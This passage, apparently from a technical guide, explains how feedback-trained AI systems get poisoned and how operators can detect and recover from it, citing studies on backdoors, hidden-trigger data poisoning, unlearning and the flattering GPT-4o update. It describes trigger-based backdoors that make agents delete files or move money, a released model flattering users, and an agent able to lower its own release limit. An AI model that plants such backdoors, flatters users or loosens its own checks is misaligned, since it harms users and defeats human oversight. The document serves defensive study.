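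Some researchers compare the models' internal numbers as well as their answers. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that two versions give to possible next tokens and picks out tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely. This can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the test text is about something else, which would help an operator who doesn't know what to ask. Goodfire, an AI research company, exaggerates the change in scores from training so that rare unwanted behaviour appears more often. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies differences between scores, and separately analyses how the weights changed. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), comparing internals could hypothetically have revealed the flattery in the GPT-4o update before release. These methods are promising, but an update based on feedback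 mixes signals about thousands of subjects, so 60 false ratings may leave much fainter traces than fine-tuning on one subject.

Comparing versions can also miss two kinds of attack. If an attacker planted a trigger phrase that no honest user types, the phrase won't appear in live inputs until the attacker uses it. A slow attack changes the system only slightly from one version to the next, so the operator should also compare each candidate with an older version that independent reviewers have checked.

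### Patching malware detectors with users' corrections

Some systems apply a correction on a customer's own computer, where the operator can't run a full test. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) proposed an early method for estimating whether such a correction is safe to apply. The paper deals with detectors of malicious macros, which are small programs inside Microsoft Office documents. When a detector flags a harmless document, the customer can add the file's digital fingerprint to a list of exceptions, but the exception stops working once someone edits the document, because the fingerprint changes. Otherwise the customer has to report the error and wait weeks or months for a new model.

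Their detector has two stages. A neural network called MalConv turns each macro into a list of numbers, x. A linear classifier then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x, where w is the list of weights. At the standard threshold of zero, a positive score means malware. When a user reports a mistake, the method changes the weights to

w′ = w + τyx, where τ = (1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖².

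Here y is 1 if the file is malware and −1 if it is harmless, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. Suppose a harmless file scores 0.6 and ‖x‖² is 4. Then τ is (1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.4, and the file's new score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, which is safely on the harmless side. The method is called passive-aggressive because it leaves the weights alone when the file was already classified correctly, and otherwise makes the smallest change that fully corrects the error.

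Developers who train a model this way usually cap τ so that one mislabelled file can't do much damage. Raff and colleagues removed the cap because customers expect a single report to fix the problem. The update also lowers the scores of files that resemble the corrected one. This is useful when the report is true, but if a user marks malware as harmless, the model becomes more likely to miss similar malware.

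To warn of bad corrections, the method estimates their effect on the detector's AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every malicious file outranks every harmless one. Measuring AUC properly requires the training files, which are too large and too sensitive to send to customers. The vendor instead sorts them into 1,024 clusters of similar files and sends only each cluster's centre, its size and the share of its files that are malicious. The customer's software then calculates

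A(w) = Σ sᵢaᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the number of files in cluster i. If the detector gives the centre of the cluster a score of zero or more, aᵢ is the share of malicious files in it, and otherwise aᵢ is the share of harmless ones. The estimated effect of a correction is A(w′) minus A for the original detector. If the result is, say, below −0.05, the software can refuse the correction and ask an expert to look at the file. Comparing with the original detector, and not with the latest version, keeps many small losses from adding up unnoticed.

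As printed, the formula estimates accuracy at a threshold of zero, not AUC. It still worked as a warning in the team's test. They swapped the labels of training files, applied these false corrections, and found that the estimated damage closely matched the real damage.

The data came from 1,101,407 documents with macros, 449,535 of them malicious according to at least five antivirus products. The team also had 58 harmless files that a deployed detector had repeatedly flagged, mostly from two financial programs that many businesses use. They showed the detector these files one at a time, corrected it after each mistake, and repeated the test in 200 random orders. On average, the detector made 2.5 mistakes on the 58 files, compared with 34 without corrections. The table gives its performance on a much larger test set at the threshold chosen before the corrections.

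| | Before corrections | After all 58 files |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 58.35% | 28.17% |
| Harmless files flagged | 0.1005% | 0.0014% |

The corrections halved the share of malware caught, but the AUC hardly changed. Raff and colleagues explain in their slides that AUC measures how well a detector ranks files, not whether its threshold is set correctly. If the customer sends the new weights to the vendor, the vendor can reset the threshold within seconds, which restores detection to about 58% and still clears all 58 files. But the update would have passed a check of AUC alone before anyone fixed the threshold. Operators should test the whole system as they will release it, including the threshold.

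The estimate would also do little to stop an attacker with a narrow target. With 1,024 clusters, getting the detector to accept one average-sized cluster of pure malware lowers the estimate by only about 0.001, so a limit of 0.05 would allow about 51 of them. The vendor's main detector caught 99.65% of malware in the test but couldn't learn from single reports, so Raff and colleagues suggest switching a customer to the correctable detector after the first persistent false positive. Even a single false report could then cut that customer's detection rate from 99.65% to about 58%. The study explicitly excluded adversaries, and its label-swapping test measured careless errors rather than ones an attacker chose.

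### A flattering update that passed its tests

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a company with extensive testing can still release a harmful update based on feedback. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's fixed tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The small group of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, although staff had been discussing this risk for some time.

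Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was not an independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. If users rate agreeable answers highly during training, they will probably do the same in the test. A larger A/B test would have measured this preference more precisely without showing that it was a problem.

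OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fast response left many people exposed for several days.

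OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to testing by hand, consider trying some updates on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. In its earlier statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither statement reports how well the new process works.

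OpenAI describes a mistake in how it used ratings and doesn't report any false ones. No attacker was involved, so the case isn't evidence that outsiders can steer ChatGPT, and it doesn't show how many false ratings that would take or whether OpenAI's screening would remove them. The pressure towards flattery came from ordinary users across the whole service, which a group of fake accounts would struggle to match.

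The case shows that ratings can help change the behaviour of a large commercial model, and that such a change can pass a serious set of tests. It also suggests that a narrow attack would last longer. The company needed two days of monitoring to conclude that something was wrong, even though the flattery affected all kinds of conversation. A false answer about one airline's refunds would produce far fewer complaints.

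### Staged release and automatic rollback

In their slides, Raff and colleagues joke that security vendors include a staged release in their process and then skip it. In a staged release, the operator first gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and increases the share only if the results stay within limits. The other users keep the old version and serve as a comparison. If a measure crosses its limit, software returns everyone to the old version.

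Releasing an update to a small share of traffic limits the harm it can do, but gives the operator less data to learn from. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, about one in a thousand of them about refunds, and sends 1% of all requests to the new version. That version gets about ten refund questions a day, so collecting 100 takes ten days, while Cursor's cycle of about five hours would yield only about two. An operator who releases that often can't rely on live monitoring to catch problems on rare topics and has to test them with prepared cases. Outcomes such as chargebacks are also slow to appear, so a bank could keep the previous version running on a small random share of payments until the chargebacks arrive.

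Attackers can also abuse automatic rollback. If a rise in complaints triggers it, an attacker can send false complaints about a new version that closes a loophole, and the rollback will reopen it. Rollback is safer when it depends on evidence users can't produce, such as a fixed set of test cases the operator runs on the live version every hour. A sudden rise in complaints can instead pause the rollout and alert a person.

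Operators could also use the new version for most requests and the old one for those that the update may have broken. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether any signal could predict those requests, using five upgrades of open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On one large multiple-choice test, low confidence in the new version's answer predicted negative flips well when the researchers already knew that the old version had been right, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. Without that knowledge, which an operator wouldn't have in live use, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

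Sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version gave a clear gain in only one of the three examples that Sheng and Lu highlight. In that example, a signal based on comparing the two versions caught 5 of 17 negative flips, and overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the old version got some requests wrong that the new version had answered correctly, which roughly cancelled the gains. Sheng and Lu also chose the signal for each example after seeing the results. The approach may be even less suitable for catching false feedback, since preference tuning can make a model more confident in an answer that attackers approved.

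*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, made by the researchers' employer, Fastino Labs, that automates the whole cycle of updating, testing and reverting. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of a small deployed model, groups its failures by cause, writes new training examples and retrains the model. By default, it accepts a new version only if the version scores at least 0.96 on the failures and gets no more than two previously correct cases wrong. The new version must also pass the tests from the previous update, so that errors already fixed don't return. Each retraining starts from the original base model, so reverting to an earlier dataset also removes the effects of the later one.

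In one trial, a model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories, such as asking for a translation or changing a user name, and got 453 wrong. The agent's first update fixed 450 of these errors and kept 197 of 198 previously correct answers. The agent then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining errors, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. This was still well above the 96% minimum, but the agent also reverts after any fall from the previous version, so it discarded the second update and kept the first. If both scores refer to the same 453 cases, the difference is about four answers, which could be chance, but reverting did little harm.

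The trial used public test data, and the agent rejected the second update before releasing it, so the result is evidence for the guardrail but not for rollback in live use. The 99.3% is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle new requests, because it trained on corrected versions of the failures and then measured its success on the same failures.

Atreja and colleagues also ran seven simulations in which the share of log records containing errors that would teach the model the wrong behaviour, such as false premises and swapped labels, rose from 15% to 25% to 40% over three batches. On school mathematics problems, the agent's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, while a model retrained on every log fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. The agent was designed to keep the earlier version whenever a new one scored lower, so its results could not fall.

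Another experiment on the same problems suggests that most of the benefit came from filtering the data. The agent reached 72.2% with perfect corrections for every record, 71.2% when trained on clean data alone, and about 64% when retrained on everything. The errors in these tests came from a program that corrupted records in fixed ways, not from an attacker who had studied the agent.

An attacker who did study it would probably target the tests. The agent takes its training examples, list of failures and previously correct cases from the same logs, with verdicts from automatic scoring, another language model or a human reviewer. Someone who can falsify those verdicts can influence both what the model learns and whether the update passes. The agent may also lower the 0.96 limit when it decides that training can't fix the remaining errors. To protect this loop from signal injection, the operator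 would have to add separately labelled test cases and set limits that the agent can't change.

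## Reviewing updates, tracing their sources and undoing damage

The agent from Fastino Labs can lower its own release limit, but a person should make that decision, because whoever controls the limit controls every later release. People can't make every decision in the loop, though, because someone who had to approve five updates a day would probably soon stop reading them.

### Which decisions need a person

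The operator can sort decisions by how much harm a wrong update could do before anyone noticed and reversed it. A code-completion model that gets worse gives programmers poor suggestions until the next version arrives, but if a hospital's model stops warning about a dangerous drug combination, patients may bleed, and reloading the old weights won't undo that harm.

| Change | Harm if the change is wrong | Who decides |
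|---|---|---|
| A fraud threshold moves within 0.03 of its last checked value | Somewhat more missed frauds or false alarms | Software, with a weekly report to a person |
| New code-completion weights pass every test | Poor suggestions for a few hours | Software |
| A new rule suppresses a whole category of fraud alerts | Thefts that no analyst sees, so no override reveals the mistake | One person who did not propose the rule |
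| New weights for drug-interaction alerts | Injuries that nobody can reverse | Two people, one of them a clinician |
| A change to the tests, their limits or the list of trusted senders | Any later update could pass wrongly | Two people outside the team that trains the model |

People can also approve a range in advance, as in the first row, and let the software act freely inside it. This saves their attention for unusual changes.

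Stopping updates should be easier than restarting them. Any reviewer on duty could freeze updates, but resuming them would need the same approval as a risky release. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding before an incident what should trigger such actions and who has the authority to take them.

### Separating senders, trainers and approvers

People whose signals are used to train an update should not also approve it. If the analyst who dismisses fraud alerts also approves the next fraud model, a fraud ring has to bribe only one person. A bank can divide the work so that analysts give verdicts, engineers train the model, someone else keeps the held-out test set, and an approver compares the results. A model trained on a false verdict then has to pass a test that the analyst can't change.

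A company with three employees can't give each of these roles to a different person. It can still bar people from approving updates that contain their own signals, and pay an outside firm to keep the test cases.

The same rule should apply to software accounts. Zhang and colleagues include a compromised model repository among the threats to a live system. An intruder there can replace the model file after it has passed its tests, without needing any false signals. To prevent this, the release software can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the tested version, and the training account should not have permission to write to the release store.

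An approver who sees only a passing score adds little protection. To judge an update, the approver needs to see at least which answers changed, which topics had the fastest growth in signals, and what share of signals came from the largest senders.

### What a random sample can find

A reviewer can't read 100,000 signals before each release but may be able to read 300. If a share f of a large batch is false, the chance that n randomly chosen records include at least one false record is

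1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average the sample contains three false records. The reviewer must still recognise one of them, and if the chance of recognising each is d, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

| Share of the batch that is false | Chance of recognising a false record | Chance of catching at least one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
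| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.006% | 100% | 2% |

A reviewer who recognises half of the false records would have to read about 600 to get back to 95%. The last row shows the airline attack, with 60 false ratings in a million. A random sample will almost certainly miss them. But if the operator notices that ratings about the refund policy have jumped from 40 to 100 and samples five of those 100, the sample has about a 99% chance of including a false one. So reviewers should divide their time between a random sample of everything and the groups that have changed most.

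One wrong record doesn't prove an attack. If honest analysts click the wrong button 5% of the time, a sample of 300 records contains about 15 honest mistakes and perhaps three false signals. The reviewer should look for errors that share a sender or topic, or that all push the model in the same direction.

### What reviewers can recognise

Some poisoned records contain nothing a reader could identify as wrong. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the records contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these records, never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training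 data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and in English otherwise.

Adding harmless records therefore made the poisoning more effective. Training for longer on the 5,000 records alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned records produced German in at most 4% of answers. Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned records, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link the hidden tendency to the task, and the tendency then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The added records contain the same task without the name or the tendency, so training links the tendency to the name instead.

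The number experiment used a model trained on the output of a copy of itself, which few attackers could arrange. But a second experiment used real bird names from a book published in 1838. In the poisoned records, the answers to Michael's questions were names that have since gone out of use. When trained on 600 of these records alone, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 records with names still in use, the share rose to 71.9%. A reviewer might notice that the names were old but would have little reason to suspect an attack. In both experiments the attacker supplied complete training records, which a rating button does not allow.

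An engineer who trained a test model on the suspicious records alone would have found almost nothing, so the operator should also test a model trained on the full mixture.

Even when a record contains an error, experts may disagree about it, as the reviewers in the Seoul hospital study often did. Repetition may also make careful reading harder. Prescribers in Birmingham overrode nearly every allergy alert, and a reviewer who approves 99 honest records for every false one could fall into the same habit. Neither study measured how often people catch poisoned training data, so an operator can't take a value for d from them and has to measure it.

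One way to measure d, the share of false records a reviewer catches, is to mix records whose answers the operator already knows into the reviewer's queue, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 75 of 100 planted false records, d is about 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 83%. If d is 0.75, the reviewer needs to read about 400 records for a 95% chance of catching at least one false record in a batch where 1% are false. With only 20 planted false records and the same catch rate, the interval would run from about 51% to 91%, which is too wide to be much use.

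Comparing catch rates early and late in a shift can reveal fatigue. If a reviewer catches 85% of planted cases in the first hour and 60% in the third, shorter shifts would help more than a larger sample. Planted cases also make false records more common, which may help reviewers stay alert.

The test also needs planted honest records, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Planted false records should imitate recent attacks, and the operator has to remove them all before training. The test measures skill better than honesty, because a bribed reviewer can catch every planted case and still approve an accomplice's records. A second reviewer should therefore independently check some of the same records.

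### A recovery procedure

Suppose a bank releases a new fraud model every Monday. On Thursday, April 30, an investigator confirms that a fraud ring has been getting alerts about its activity dismissed. Version 39 is in use, and the earliest known false override dates from April 8. The bank could recover in seven steps.

1. **Freeze updates.** The bank stops training, automatic threshold changes and additions to any shared memory, but keeps recording new signals. It copies the logs and model files to a place that the suspects can't reach. If the harm is continuing, it can also use narrower measures that O'Brien and colleagues describe, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the system, or switching off one feature.

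2. **Return to the last trusted version.** A version is trustworthy only if its training data ended before the attack began, so the bank restores version 36, released on April 6. This choice is provisional, because nobody knows yet when the attack started. The bank also restores the threshold and memory from the same date.

3. **Identify the suspect signals and every version they reached.** Starting from the confirmed false overrides, investigators look for others with the same sender, device, merchant or timing. They find one from March 4, which entered version 32 on March 9. If each version starts from the previous one's weights, all eight versions from 32 to 39 are suspect, and the bank must go back to version 31. The records that link signals to versions make this search possible. The bank also has to trace copies of the signals in test sets and in any data it gave to partners.

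4. **Remove the signals.** The bank takes them out of every training set, threshold calculation and memory, including any rules derived from them. It keeps them in quarantine as evidence, and so that it can release any that turn out to be honest.

5. **Retrain.** Starting from version 31, the bank trains on the remaining signals from March and April. It doesn't have to repeat the original training. Systems that learn from rewards for their own actions, like Cursor's, are harder to repair this way, because the signals from those weeks describe the actions of the poisoned versions. Such an operator may have to release the trusted version and collect new data.

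6. **Retest.** The new version must pass the usual tests and a set built from the attack, with variants the ring didn't use. The usual tests alone are not enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with a planted backdoor averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and clean models of the same size averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples.

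7. **Notify those affected.** The bank scores the payments from the attack period again with the restored version, to find customers who lost money to frauds that the poisoned versions approved. It also tells partners that use its model or data. Customers who are still at risk need a warning much earlier, and O'Brien and colleagues put notices to customers and regulators in the same stage as the first restrictions, before any repair.

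If the bank goes back to version 31, it loses eight weeks of learning, including anything the model had learned about new kinds of fraud. Until the retrained version is ready, analysts can block known criminal accounts with a simple list. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend agreeing on fallback systems with customers in advance, because a company whose customers depend on a feature will hesitate to switch it off. Their plan works only while the developer controls access to the model. A bank that has given its model to other companies can ask them to go back to an older version but can't do it for them.

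### Why later honest updates may not repair the model

Stopping the false signals and letting honest ones gradually repair the damage is easier, and it works for the bank's threshold, which honest verdicts pull back to its proper level. It's much less reliable for a model's weights, because a training record mainly corrects the behaviour it involves. If nobody asks about the airline's refund policy for a month, that month's honest ratings may leave the false answer unchanged.

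Training a backdoored model further on clean text can weaken the backdoor, but the speed varies. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, it depended on how they had mixed the poisoned records into the earlier training. They compared only three mixtures, too few to explain the difference.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an agent that uses software tools, so that a trigger such as a place name or a language made it delete files or transfer money. They then fine-tuned the agent on a second backdoor, a stronger intervention than ordinary honest updates. This erased the first backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor survived in some form, sometimes intact and sometimes with the old trigger setting off the new action.

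The team then trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. This also removed almost all the surviving first backdoors, without the defender needing to know their triggers. The method could help an operator who suspects a backdoor but can't find the records that caused it. But all the tests used one model with eight billion weights, and traces of the first trigger remained in its internal calculations. An attacker who expected this defence might also plant something harder to remove.

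Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, offer two possible reasons why clean training can fail. First, poisoned records may move the weights further than ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more training. Second, they may move the weights in a direction that clean records hardly affect, so training on clean records does little to move them back. The team found support for both explanations in simple linear models, but this doesn't show that they hold for a large language model.

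### Retraining or unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it largely to satisfy requests to delete personal data. It could save an operator a lot of computing if it also removed the effects of poisoned data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The attacks included general degradation of an image classifier and targeted attacks on both that classifier and GPT-2, an older language model. No method matched retraining at both removing the poison and keeping the model accurate.

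The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train it on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed against targeted attacks, even though overall accuracy was good. Two other methods reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. It too assumed that the operator had already identified the poisoned data.

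It's also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A common check tries to guess, from the model's loss on a record, whether the record was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on this check. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive one. Before training, they added random noise ξ of size ε to some records and kept a copy of it. After unlearning, they took g, the direction in which changing the original record would raise the model's loss fastest, and calculated

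I = (g·ξ) / (ε‖g‖).

If the model retains no trace of the noise, the average of I over many records is zero. The averages were still above zero, so the model still retained some trace of the records. An operator could add a few harmless records marked this way to each update and later use them to test whether a removal method works on its model.

Unlearning does better on ordinary mistakes. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, tested it on 310,009 food photographs, about 20% of them with wrong labels. The best method gave the mislabelled photographs random labels and trained the model briefly on the whole set. It reached 73.1% accuracy in 41 minutes, while retraining reached 74.2% in 422 minutes. They ran each method only once on these photographs and measured average accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether a narrow attack has survived. Unlearning may be good enough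 for a bank whose analysts were careless, but a bank that had been attacked would need stronger evidence.

Retraining is also limited, because it removes only the records that investigators found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the manipulated records they treated as found. Even removing 80% of the manipulated records did not undo the harm. In the airline attack, finding 48 of the 60 false ratings would leave 12 among the 40 honest ones, or 23% of the remaining ratings on that topic. The operator would probably do better to quarantine all 100 ratings and release the honest ones as reviewers confirm them.

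Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method in the same study, needed far less information. It weakens the weights that matter most to the identified records. It removed a backdoor when the team gave it only 10% of the poisoned images, though the model also lost considerable accuracy. It failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. This is worrying for feedback loops because a false override is also a wrong label. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

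*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for operators who no longer have their training data. It corrects the model's weights using a small set of new examples that imitate the suspected corruption. It nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to the model's other abilities, but the operator has to know roughly what the attack looked like.

An attacker might also interfere with the removal itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how users can make some unlearning methods much slower by submitting carefully chosen records and later asking for their deletion.

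On this evidence, an operator that has been attacked should return to a trusted version of the model and retrain it, leaving out every record it has good reason to doubt. Unlearning is more useful as a temporary measure, or when retraining is impossible. Keeping old versions and their training data means retraining takes much less computation, because the operator can start from the last trusted weights. An operator that trains 50 models on separate groups of accounts can reduce the computation further, since it needs to retrain only the models whose groups contained suspect records.

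### Laws and official guidance

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems once its duties apply | Feedback loops, data poisoning and fallback plans |
| NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | Advice | Names and classes for attacks and defences |
| Joint guidance on AI data security, from CISA and partners | Advice | Origin, integrity and protection of data |
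| FDA predetermined change control plans | Authorised plans bind the manufacturer; the guidance on writing them is advice | Planned updates to medical devices |

The AI Act has the most direct rule on learning from use. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing what the system later takes in, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". Under the article, developers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which could include keeping an earlier version ready.

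A separate paragraph on attackers calls, where appropriate, for "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the training data, which covers recovery as well as prevention. But the paragraph begins with "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it isn't obvious how this applies to a bribed employee or to a customer who is entitled to rate answers but does so dishonestly. The article also doesn't specify how many signals someone must review or how quickly an operator must undo an update.

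These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud model may not count as high-risk.

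NIST's taxonomy imposes no duties, but it gives operators a shared vocabulary for reporting attacks.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on AI data security with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to track where their data came from and to use digital signatures to authenticate changes to it. A signature can show that a particular analyst gave a verdict and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the verdict was true.

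The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates updates to medical devices, can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device. This predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what their effects could be. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, but a significant change outside the plan may need a new authorisation. The plan works like the approved ranges described earlier, with a regulator setting the range. False feedback could still produce a permitted kind of change, so a manufacturer whose device learns from overrides should specify in the plan who supplies the labels and who checks them.
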